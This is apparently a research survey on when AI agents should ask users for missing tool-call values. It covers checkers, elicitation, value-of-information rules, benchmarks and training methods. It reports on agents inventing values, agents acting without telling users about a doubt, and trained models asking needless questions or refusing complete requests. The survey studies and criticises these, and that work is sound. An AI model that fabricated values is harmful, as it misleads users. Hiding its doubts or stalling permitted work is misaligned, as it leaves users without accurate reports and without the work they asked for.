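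Calls with many values are worse. If a checker wrongly flags each correct value with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a correct call with *k* values is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

With a false alarm rate of 5% per value, a call with four values has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and a call with ten has a 40% chance.

Real checkers can do worse than this. *CAST* used GPT-4.1 to check an agent's actions, and it flagged about two-thirds of the correct ones. Checkers trained for the job flagged 15% to 18%. GPT-4.1's false alarms led to unnecessary revisions, and the agent's average success rate fell from 31.7% without a checker to 22.8%. The trained checkers hardly changed the success rate, but they made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks on which it would succeed four times in a row rose from 11.5% to as much as 19.5%. These checkers also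 looked for broken rules and wrong tools, so invented values account for only part of the effect.

### Showing the value to the user

A user can catch errors that no program can, such as a deadline in the wrong field. But asking the user to check adds a question even when every value is right, as Genie's confirmations do.

If the user can undo the action, the agent can instead act and say which value it used, but agents don't reliably disclose this on their own. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a tool for reversing their actions, and some that had previously held back then acted. Twelve agents acted when the search had counted a second record, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases. Having a program add the period to the reply automatically would be safer.

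Users can also be wrong. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. A grounding check would find a source for "empty" in the user's message. Agents went ahead less often after this false claim (28% of the time) than when the user said nothing about the contents (67%). But when users falsely said that only one reservation matched, agents went ahead more often, 78% of the time instead of 65%. So a system should check a claim against the records where it can, even if the user has confirmed it.

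### What should follow a failed check

After a failed check, the system can first try to look up the value. If the source exists but the value has the wrong form, as with "March to May 2023", a program can convert it. The system should ask the user only if both fail, and it should name the missing value.

The write gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the agent similar choices. Before each call that would change something, a program compares the call with earlier tool results, and a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the call follows the rules. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of at most 5%, which should keep false alarms down. If the call fails a check, the gate lists the problems, and the agent must fix the call, get the missing details from the user or say why it can't do what the user wants.

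Just telling the model to try again works poorly, because it helps calls pass the checks more than it helps the model find the right values. Garimella and colleagues let six small models revise a rejected call up to 15 times, with only "No" as feedback. The share of calls that passed all three stages rose from 44% to 59%, but agreement with the reference answers rose only from 0.51 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also processed seven to eight times as much text.

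More detailed feedback can give a model contradictory instructions when the request is incomplete. If a date has no source, Garimella and colleagues' checker returns an instruction not to invent values and to leave the argument out. If the model then leaves out a required date, the next instruction is to include all the parameters. The checker never returns an instruction to ask the user, which is the only right answer.

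### Letting the tool ask

A tool can also request a missing value from the user while a call is in progress. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, calls this elicitation. The server that runs the tool sends the request through the application the user is using. In form mode, the application shows a form with the fields the server describes. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page, so that passwords and other sensitive details don't pass through the application. Vercel, a web hosting company, suggests using elicitation when a tool has to choose between two accounts or confirm a deletion.

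For the profit and loss report, the server would receive a call without dates, show the user a form with two date fields and then run the report. The model doesn't see the question, according to git.cynarski.dev's *Elicitation* (2026), so it can't answer with a guess. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, according to the same guide, a server working over the web can no longer send the user a request in the middle of a call. Instead, the tool reports that it needs more input, and the exchange continues over several rounds.

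Elicitation helps only if the model leaves the value out. If the schema marks both dates as required, the model may fill in 01/01/2024 and 12/31/2024, and the server will find no missing value to ask for. A developer can avoid this by making the dates optional in the schema that the model sees, while the server still requires them before it runs the report.

It doesn't prevent needless questions, however. The server normally receives the call but not the conversation, so if the model leaves out dates that the user has already given, the user will have to give them again in the form. The application could reduce this by searching the conversation for the dates and filling in the form, so that the user only has to confirm them.

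## When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time the user spends answering it. An agent that is 80% sure of a value should ask before sending a payment, but probably not before running a report that takes seconds to repeat. Weighing the two requires an estimate of how likely the guess is to be right, which models often judge poorly.

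### The basic rule

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong action costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs c. Guessing costs L when the guess is wrong and nothing when it is right, so its average cost is (1 − p)L. Asking costs c every time. The agent should ask when:

(1 − p)L > c

This is the same as asking whenever p is below 1 − c/L.

Say a question takes up 15 seconds of the user's time. Running a profit and loss report for the wrong period costs 30 seconds, because the user notices and the agent runs it again. A payment to the wrong supplier costs two hours of phone calls. With these made-up figures, guessing has the following average costs:

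| Chance the guess is right | Report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 seconds | 84 minutes |
| 80% | 6 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 0.3 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.03 seconds | 7 seconds |

The agent should ask wherever the figure is above 15 seconds. For the report, it should ask only if its guess is more likely to be wrong than right. For the payment, it should ask unless it is about 99.8% sure, so no single confidence threshold suits both.

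The rule can also help a developer choose between a model that pauses more often and one that acts more often. If one request in five is incomplete, GPT-5.4 would pause about 16 more times per 100 requests than Qwen3.6-27B and take about 4 fewer wrong actions, based on Liu and Han's figures. If every pause counts as a question, GPT-5.4 is the better choice when a wrong action is at least four times as bad as a question.

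Asking a question or taking a wrong action can do more harm than it seems. If the user has gone home, a 15-second question may hold up the work until morning. A wrong action may harm someone other than the user, such as a customer whose invoice goes to a stranger.

Rules for deciding when to ask a question are older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described one in 1999 for LookOut, a program that scanned a user's email for meetings to schedule. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

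### Adding a lookup

An agent can often look a value up instead of guessing or asking. If a lookup takes time d and always finds the value, the agent should guess, ask or look the value up according to which of (1 − p)L, c and d is smallest. If a lookup takes 3 seconds and the guess is 80% likely to be right, the report agent should look the period up, since guessing would lose 6 seconds on average and asking would take 15. If the guess is 99% likely to be right, the agent should run the report with its guess.

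If a lookup takes d seconds and succeeds with probability r, and asking the user takes c seconds, then trying the lookup first and asking only if it fails takes d + (1 − r)c seconds on average. This is faster than asking straight away if d < rc. A 3-second lookup is therefore worth trying before a 15-second question if it works more than one time in five.

This assumes that a successful lookup returns the right value. If a search returns only one of two matching customers, the agent will be much more confident than it should be.

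### Several missing values

Suppose a user writes "Email Alex the report". There are two contacts called Alex, and the agent assigns a 60% probability to Alex Chen and 40% to Alex Moore. It is 90% sure that "the report" is the profit and loss report rather than the expense report. If the two uncertainties are independent, its best guess has a 54% chance of getting both the recipient and the report right. Sending the wrong email wastes 10 minutes.

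| What the agent asks | Chance of being right afterwards | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | – |
| Which report? | 60% | 36 seconds |
| Which Alex? | 90% | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| Both | 100% | 4 minutes 36 seconds |

The last figure is the expected value of perfect information, which is the agent's average gain from learning everything it is unsure about and therefore the most that any set of questions can be worth.

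If each question takes 45 seconds, the agent should first ask which Alex the user means. Asking which report to send isn't worth the time yet, because the right report does little good if the email goes to the wrong person. Once the agent knows which Alex, the chance of error is 10% and the question about the report is worth a minute, so the agent should ask it too.

An agent that evaluates questions one at a time can ask too few. Suppose a request omits two values, each with two equally likely options. A wrong result carries a loss of L, and each question carries a penalty of 0.3L. Either answer alone raises the chance of being right from 25% to 50%, which reduces the expected loss by only 0.25L, so the agent asks neither question. Asking both would reduce the expected loss by 0.75L, which exceeds the combined penalty of 0.6L.

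Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general version of the rule. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs b, and let b_y be its beliefs after hearing answer y. The value of question q is:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum runs over the possible answers. The agent finds the question with the largest VoI(q) − c, asks it if that value is positive, and otherwise acts without asking. If a right action has value 0, a wrong one has value −L, and the answer always reveals the right action, then VoI(q) = (1 − p)L.

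Dong and colleagues had language models estimate all of these quantities. The model gives a probability for each thing the user might want, predicts the possible answers to a question, and then estimates the probabilities again given each answer. To keep this manageable, the researchers allowed only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

One test combined two guessing games. Identifying an animal from a list of 100 earned 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a patient's conversation with a doctor earned 10. In an example where the penalty per question was the same in both games, the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tried nine settings for the rival methods and reported the best.

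| Cost per question | Score with value of information | Best rival score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The method did well when the penalty for asking a question was low and badly when it was high. At the highest penalty, it did worse than an agent that never asked anything, which scored 0, so it was asking questions that weren't worth the penalty. This was probably because the model overestimated how much it would learn from the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

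In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on cooking tasks where simulated users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the agent was shown examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without examples, it satisfied about half, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions.

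A common alternative is to choose questions by information gain, which is how much the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty. In *CLAIM* (2026), which trains models to ask about unclear queries, this worked better than ignoring information gain. But an answer can greatly reduce uncertainty without changing what the agent should do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on ambiguous factual questions. Methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave about as many correct answers as the team's own method but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

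### Estimating the chance of being right

A simple way to estimate p is to have the model answer several times and count how often it gives the same answer. But the answers can vary because the request is unclear or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Asking the user helps only if the request is unclear.

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to separate the two by simulating what users might mean. The model writes a clarifying question and then makes up ten answers to it. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the spread across the groups measures how unclear the request is. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated answers were about awards won and 20% about nominations. The measure is entropy:

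H = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

Here P(g) is the share of answers in group g. An 80–20 split gives 0.72 bits, an even split gives 1, and complete agreement gives 0.

Zhang and Choi tested how well this entropy predicted which of a model's responses would improve after clarification. The AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, although the method was the best of four in four of the six combinations of task and model. When GPT-3 answered factual questions, clarifying the 30% with the highest entropy gave 49% of the improvement available from clarifying all of them. With a small Llama 2 model it gave 26%, slightly worse than choosing questions at random.

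These models are very old, and newer ones may do much better. The task is also harder than spotting an unclear request, because the method has to predict whether the model would use the answer correctly.

More recent work separates the two kinds of uncertainty more directly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a model to rate its confidence in an action separately from its uncertainty about the request, an approach that beat earlier methods on several tests. *Ask or Assume* describes a system in which one agent looks for missing information and another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system completed 69.4% of code repair tasks that lacked important details, significantly more than a single agent did.

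### Using the schema to estimate uncertainty

For tool calls, the schema provides another way to estimate uncertainty. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, have a language model propose several possible calls and mark any value it doesn't know. A program then gives each parameter a score:

- 1 if the call has a value for it.
- 1/n if the value is unknown and there are n possibilities.
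- 0.0001 if the value is unknown and could be almost anything, such as a date.

Multiplying these gives the score for the whole call. If a user asks for cool mode and the air conditioner has three fan speeds, the call scores 1/3. The model also proposes questions, and the program estimates how much each would raise the score of the best call. It subtracts 0.5 for each time the agent has already asked about the same parameter. If every question scores less than a tenth as much as the best call, the agent stops asking and makes the call.

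This is much more systematic than asking a model to rate its own confidence, but it leaves out two things the basic rule needs. The program treats all three fan speeds as equally likely, even if nearly everyone wants the same one. It also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so a wrong fan speed counts as much as a wrong payment.

Suri and colleagues tested their agent on tasks involving documents, cars, shares, travel and files. A simulated user answered its questions and then made an average of between two and three follow-up requests per task. The results below are for GPT-4o. A call counts as correct if its parameters match the reference.

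| Method | Ambiguous: correct calls | Ambiguous: questions per task | Explicit: correct calls | Explicit: questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that can ask | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Prompt to look for ambiguity first | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
| Questions chosen by information gain | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| Ordinary agent with extra schema information | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
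| Suri and colleagues' agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

The new agent got more calls right than the ordinary agent with about half as many questions, so it improved on both errors. But it still asked about one question per task when the user had supplied everything, and only slightly more when the request was ambiguous. The ordinary agent's questions rose by a similar proportion, about a quarter, between explicit and ambiguous tasks. So the new method mostly asks fewer questions on both kinds of task, and isn't much better at telling them apart.

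Many of the avoided questions were probably repeats. In a smaller test, adding a penalty for asking about the same parameter again cut questions by 18% on ambiguous tasks and 27% on explicit ones, with almost no effect on accuracy.

### Do models ask when they are unsure?

The simplest option is to tell a model to ask when it is unsure. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a player describes one of three grids of coloured squares and the model must pick it out. A description such as "Bottom left is bright pink" may fit only one grid, or it may fit two.

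The researchers first had each model choose a grid five times without asking questions. They took the most common choice as the model's answer and measured its confidence by how much the five choices agreed. They then ran the game again and told the models to ask for clarification when uncertain. The table covers about 480 rounds.

| Model | Accuracy without asking | Confidence | Ask rate | Accuracy without asking, on the rounds it later asked about |
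|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | 0% | – |

GPT-5-mini was fairly good at choosing when to ask. It asked mostly on rounds that were difficult for it, and more often when the grids looked alike. Its original choice was wrong on 29% of the rounds it asked about. If the answers had always led it to the right choice, its questions would have been worth asking whenever a mistake was at least 3.5 times as bad as a question.

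The larger Qwen model asked about rounds that were no harder for it than the rest. On the full set of nearly 12,000 rounds, it chose slightly better, with 63% accuracy on the rounds it asked about and 71% overall. The smaller Qwen model was wrong almost half the time and practically never asked.

Ali and colleagues also read the larger Qwen model's 116 questions and judged only 42% relevant to the task. Many were generic, such as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" One of the researchers answered every question, but the model's accuracy on these rounds fell from 78% to 74%. By the rule above, these questions weren't worth asking, however little effort they took to answer, because the answers didn't improve accuracy.

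Longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix this. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only a little. The model apparently used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whatever it assumed the user meant.

### When to ask during a long task

On a long task, a late answer may be less useful because the agent has already acted on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report for calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. But a question asked too early can be needless, since the agent might have found the answer itself a few steps later.

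To measure how much timing matters, Gulati and colleagues used 84 of the shortened tasks from LHAW. They stopped the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing detail at a set point, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." They chose that point based on how many actions the agent needed for the complete version of the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three runs succeeded.

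| Task and missing detail | Complete request | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

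On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as having it from the start. By 30%, three-quarters of the benefit was gone, and by 70% all of it was. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. An agent should therefore check the goal before it starts.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs, such as the location of a file, can wait until about halfway through a task. The tool-use results support this only weakly. When the agent got the information at 30% or 50% of the way through, the success rate was only 3 points higher than when it never got it, or about one case in 28. The code repair results support the conclusion better, but there even information supplied at 90% helped, which also contradicts the researchers' more general claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than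 none.

Late answers also waste work. On a set of office tasks, when the agent got the missing detail 90% of the way through, 22% of its earlier actions were ones it wouldn't have taken with the complete request. The share was 0% when the detail arrived 10% of the way through. Some of those actions may still have been useful, for example if the agent learned how a database was organised.

In a separate experiment, the researchers let three models ask questions at any point in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are late for a question about the goal. The ask rates may not mean much, since GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 asked far more often in Pu and colleagues' tests on tasks from the same source.

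A sensible compromise is for the agent to start with quick lookups that change nothing, then ask about whatever is still missing before it builds or sends anything.

### What makes a good question?

A good question covers everything the agent needs and nothing else. If both report dates are missing, "Which period do you want?" covers both and interrupts the user only once. Combining questions also avoids the problem with valuing them one at a time. In the example of emailing Alex, the agent could ask "Which Alex, and do you want to send the profit and loss report?" The second half adds only a few seconds to an interruption that is already worthwhile. But that doesn't justify also asking about the output format, which has a default.

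A question should also be specific. In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.2 asked questions like "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?", while Sonnet's questions were broader. But Sonnet completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%. This suggests that specific questions aren't enough, though it doesn't show that broad questions are better, because the models differ in many other ways.

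A question is easier to answer when it offers options, which the agent can often find with a lookup. *CLEAR-KGQA* (Wen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers factual questions from a database. Given "What was Alice Walker famous for?", it finds two people of that name and asks whether the user means the British fencer or the American author. To decide whether to ask, it estimates how likely each person is from their popularity and how well their description fits the question. It then divides the entropy of these estimates by the highest value possible for that number of candidates. If the result is above a threshold, the model receives a hint that the name may be ambiguous.

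With GPT-4o and a simulated user, this raised the F1 score from 71.2 to 83.0 on questions collected from real people, and from 49.1 to 52.5 on more complex questions built from templates. The example is a little weak, though, because almost everyone who asks what Alice Walker was famous for means the author.

Options can mislead if the right one is missing. A user who wants April to March may pick "this calendar year" because it is the closest choice, so the agent should also let the user give an answer that isn't listed.

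### Acting on a stated assumption

An agent can also act on its best guess, tell the user what it assumed and let them correct it. If the user always notices a mistake and correcting it takes effort k, acting requires an average effort of (1 − p)k from the user, who has to correct only the wrong guesses but would have to answer a question every time. So if correcting the agent is no harder than answering a question, the agent should act first, however unsure it is.

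Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included such corrections in their method. When they let simulated users correct wrong answers, their agent asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. With every other method they tried on the same small Llama model, the total rose.

Real users don't always notice mistakes. If they notice with probability n, and an unnoticed mistake costs L, the average cost of acting is:

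(1 − p)[nk + (1 − n)L]

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user wants this year's report. A wrong guess takes 30 seconds to correct if the user notices it, but wastes 10 minutes if the user doesn't and relies on the wrong figures. If the agent doesn't mention the period and users notice only 30% of mistakes, acting without asking wastes 86 seconds on average, and a 15-second question is much quicker. If the agent writes "This covers January to December 2024" above the report and users notice 95% of mistakes, the average falls to 12 seconds and the question is no longer worth asking.

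The calculation works only for actions the user can undo. For a payment, k is nearly as large as L, so the agent should show its assumption before it acts, which amounts to asking a question.

LookOut offers another way to limit the damage from a wrong guess. When it found a likely date and time in an email, it filled in the appointment and let the user edit it before saving. When it couldn't identify a specific time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends more generally that a system do less under uncertainty, but do it correctly. Similarly, when it's unclear which quarter a user wants, an agent could show all four side by side, if the report takes little time and compute to run and the user only needs to read it.

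## Can training teach a model when to ask?

Training can make a model ask about missing values far more often, but it also tends to add needless questions. In the best-documented experiment, training cut a small model's rate of tool calls on incomplete requests from 69% to 27% but raised its rate of needless questions on complete requests from 2% to 10%. No published method has clearly reduced both errors. One likely reason is that some methods train almost entirely on incomplete requests, which gives the model few examples where it shouldn't ask.

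### Four possible responses

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built a test and a matching training set in which a model can call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say that it can't help, or answer directly. Every request needs information only a tool can supply, such as live prices or records from a private database, so a direct answer is always made up.

The researchers built their test from requests on the Berkeley leaderboard that came with a correct call. To make a request incomplete, they had a program pick one required parameter and a language model rewrite the request without its value. They skipped tools with only one required parameter, because removing its value leaves almost no information in the request. They also had the model write requests that the tool can almost serve, such as a request for grades when the tool holds only student records. The test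 has 1,295 complete requests, 1,062 incomplete ones and 1,295 that no available tool can serve.

The main version of the test gives the model four ready-made replies and records which one the model assigns the highest probability, instead of having it write its own. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Model | Incomplete: calls the tool | Incomplete: asks | Complete: calls the tool | Complete: asks |
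|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39 | 60 | 83 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34 | 64 | 86 | 13 |
| xLAM 7B | 31 | 60 | 58 | 30 |

The larger Qwen model was only slightly better than the smaller one, so size alone made little difference. xLAM preferred a question for 30% of complete requests, yet later models from the same family seldom ask anything on the Berkeley leaderboard, where they write their own replies. Measuring which reply a model prefers may therefore not show how often it would ask a question.

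### Fine-tuning and preference training

Ross and colleagues trained the 4B and 8B sizes of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, a small language model, in three ways. The baseline method used public examples of tool use, most of which end in a tool call. The second method added supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to imitate the right reply to each request in the When2Call training set. The third method followed the baseline training with preference training on pairs of replies, one right and one wrong.

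| 8B model | Baseline | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete: calls the tool | 69.5 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Incomplete: asks | 27.1 | 70.8 | 64.1 |
| Complete: calls the tool | 97.4 | 88.3 | 76.6 |
| Complete: asks | 1.5 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Complete: says it can't help | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| No suitable tool: says it can't help | 16.8 | 40.2 | 65.6 |
| Overall accuracy on When2Call | 49.1 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
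| Correct calls on the Berkeley test | 62.2 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

The first two columns are some of the best evidence that models invent values partly because nearly all their training examples end in a call. When the same model was given examples of missing values, it became much less likely to invent them.

The last row contains the paper's main evidence for preference training. Fine-tuning lowered the model's ordinary tool-calling accuracy by almost five points, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution, while preference training did not lower it. The 4B model's accuracy fell with both methods, from 57.9% to 51.7% with fine-tuning and to 54.0% with preference training.

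For missing values alone, fine-tuning looks better than preference training. In the same table, the preference-trained model called the tool on only 77% of complete requests, compared with 88% after fine-tuning. Decision accuracy, which averages the rates of acting on complete requests and holding back on incomplete ones, was 64% for the baseline, 81% after fine-tuning and 76% after preference training. The preference-trained model's better overall score comes from requests that no tool can serve.

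The multiple-choice format seems to penalise trained models that have learned their own way of phrasing a question. When the models wrote freely on 300 requests and GPT-4 Turbo sorted the replies, the preference-trained model's F1 score rose from 52.4 to 66.1, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's own 64.6, and the fine-tuned model's rose from 49.4 to 57.1. The paper gives no separate error rates for free writing, so it's unclear how many needless questions either model would ask.

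Suppose one request in five is incomplete and the multiple-choice rates hold. In 100 requests, the baseline would make about 14 calls despite a missing value and ask one needless question. The fine-tuned model would make about 5 such calls and ask 8 needless questions. The extra questions are worth it if an invented value does at least as much harm as a needless question, which it usually does.

### Why a contrast might help

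Fine-tuning makes the right reply more probable but never shows the model that a needless question is a mistake. A model that sees thousands of questions beside tool descriptions may learn only that questions are common there. Ross and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem when they paired tools with unrelated requests to teach the 4B model not to call tools needlessly, and the model then called them too rarely.

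A preference pair shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same request. For "Show me my profit and loss report for March to May 2023", the better reply is the tool call and the worse one is "Which period do you want?" If the request leaves out the dates, the question becomes the better reply. Since only the dates differ between the two requests, training on both pairs encourages the model to check whether dates are present.

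*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the formula for the best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimization (DPO). Ross and colleagues used a different method, reward-aware preference optimization, but it also trains on chosen and rejected replies. For each pair, DPO reduces:

loss = −log σ(β[(s⁺ − s⁻) − (r⁺ − r⁻)])

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the right and wrong replies, and r⁺ and r⁻ are those of a frozen reference copy. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as s⁺ − s⁻ grows relative to r⁺ − r⁻, and β sets how sharply it responds.

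Each pair affects the model in proportion to 1 − σ(β × the increase in the gap). This weight is 0.5 at the start if training begins from the reference model, and it falls to about 0.05 once β times the increase reaches 3. So the pairs that the model already separates well soon have little effect, and the rest of the training concentrates on the difficult ones. The wrong replies in *The Reasoning Trap* include needless refusals as well as made-up calls, so a model can't do well by always refusing.

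Other features of the preference data may help explain the 62.5%. Half of Ross and colleagues' preference data pairs correct calls with damaged ones, in which a required parameter is missing, a value is wrong or one of several calls is missing. This gives the model direct practice at what the Berkeley test measures. A call was also the right answer more often in the preference set than in the When2Call fine-tuning set, where it was right for a third of the requests. The researchers didn't test these changes separately, so the contrast between asking and calling may explain only part of the result.

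The rules for labelling replies also affect when a model learns to ask. The instructions for making training conversations in *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) tell the assistant to ask for every required value the user hasn't mentioned and never to ask about optional ones. The rule about optional values should prevent some needless questions, such as one about the output format. But the rule about required values, taken literally, teaches a model to ask for an employee number that it could look up. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has better guidance, which tells annotators to take earlier tool results into account and not to choose a question as a cautious fallback.

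### Practising on mistakes

A tool call that already has the right values can easily be turned into a training conversation, because each value can become the answer to a question. In *ASKTOACT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) took solved requests and removed between zero and several values from each, sometimes across more than one call. GPT-4 rewrote the request, either dropping the value or making it vaguer. A program discarded rewrites whose wording was too close to the original value.

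GPT-4 then wrote a question for each missing value, a template supplied the user's answer, and the assistant confirmed it. The conversation ended with the original calls. This produced 3,684 requests, of which only 296 (8%) were complete.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into 1,565 conversations, each followed by a correction. In 250 of them, the assistant asks about something the user has already stated, then acknowledges the mistake and continues correctly. In others, it repeats a question, asks a vague or irrelevant one, or fails to ask for everything that is missing. Training ignores the text of the mistakes, so the model learns to correct them without learning to make them.

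An experiment on 100 requests compared the original Llama 2 7B with two trained versions. The first four rows show the share of conversation turns with each fault, and the last row shows the share of missing values that the model never clarified.

| Fault | Original model | Ordinary conversations | With corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about a stated value | 25.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Repeats a question | 19.9% | 11.0% | 9.2% |
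| Asks vaguely | 22.3% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Asks something irrelevant | 16.5% | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Leaves a value unclarified | 36.7% | 34.3% | 26.8% |

The first and last rows both improved, so this result comes closest to reducing both errors. But most of the drop in questions about stated values came from the ordinary conversations. Adding the mistakes helped the model find more of the missing values, but it also roughly doubled the number of vague questions and increased the number of irrelevant ones by about half. Zhang and colleagues attribute those increases to extra turns in which the model tries to correct itself, though a user would still have to read the additional questions.

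The original model was also very weak, which left a lot of room for improvement. Because the paper doesn't report results for complete requests separately, a model that always opened with one sensible question could score well.

### Rewarding good questions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) used this method with AskBench, a test they built from ordinary exam questions in subjects such as maths and medicine. A language model removes details from each question and lists what it removed. Another language model plays the user and reveals a detail only if the model in training asks for it. The test involves no tools.

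The rewards depend on the list of missing details:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers at a turn meant for gathering information | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole list at once | 1.0 |
| Gives the correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

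An irrelevant question therefore loses points, though far fewer than answering too soon. A repeated question may not lose any, because the formula checks whether a question concerns something on the list but doesn't take details off the list once the user has given them.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning and tested it on 400 incomplete questions, with up to three turns for each. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. In conversations that reached an answer, the model had first obtained every missing detail 67.9% of the time, up from 21.4%. It asked another question after it had every detail in 3.0% of conversations, up from 0.3%. Fine-tuning on similar conversations raised accuracy to only 42.5% and these redundant questions to 11.1%. It also cut the model's score on a separate health test by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised that score.

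Some of the gain is unrelated to asking. On complete medical exam questions, the trained model's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. A related model, trained to correct false claims, reached 99.2%, well above GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is suspiciously high for a model of this size, and overlap between the training and test questions could explain it. The maths results are more convincing because accuracy rose from 42% to 73% on incomplete problems but only from 76% to 78% on complete ones.

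The weakness is in how the model handles complete requests. The training pool contains only questions with something missing, so answering immediately always loses two points. When the researchers tried the model on IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for agents, it asked questions on 94% of the vague tasks, up from 65%. But it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The reported rates are all consistent with 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, which would mean a drop from 8 out of 8 to 5 out of 8. That sample is tiny, but the drop is what one would expect from the reward.

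Zhao and colleagues describe the drop as a more conservative tendency that developers can tune, and treat it as a secondary issue of efficiency. But it is the main problem for someone who gives complete instructions and still gets a question. The obvious fix is to add complete requests to the training data and reward the model for answering them immediately.

### Paying only for questions that help

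A question about a missing detail isn't always useful, because the model might have succeeded without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the difference directly. At a given point in a conversation, training runs the task forward several times from the same state and with the same hidden goal. In some runs the agent first asks about a particular detail, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is:

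g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

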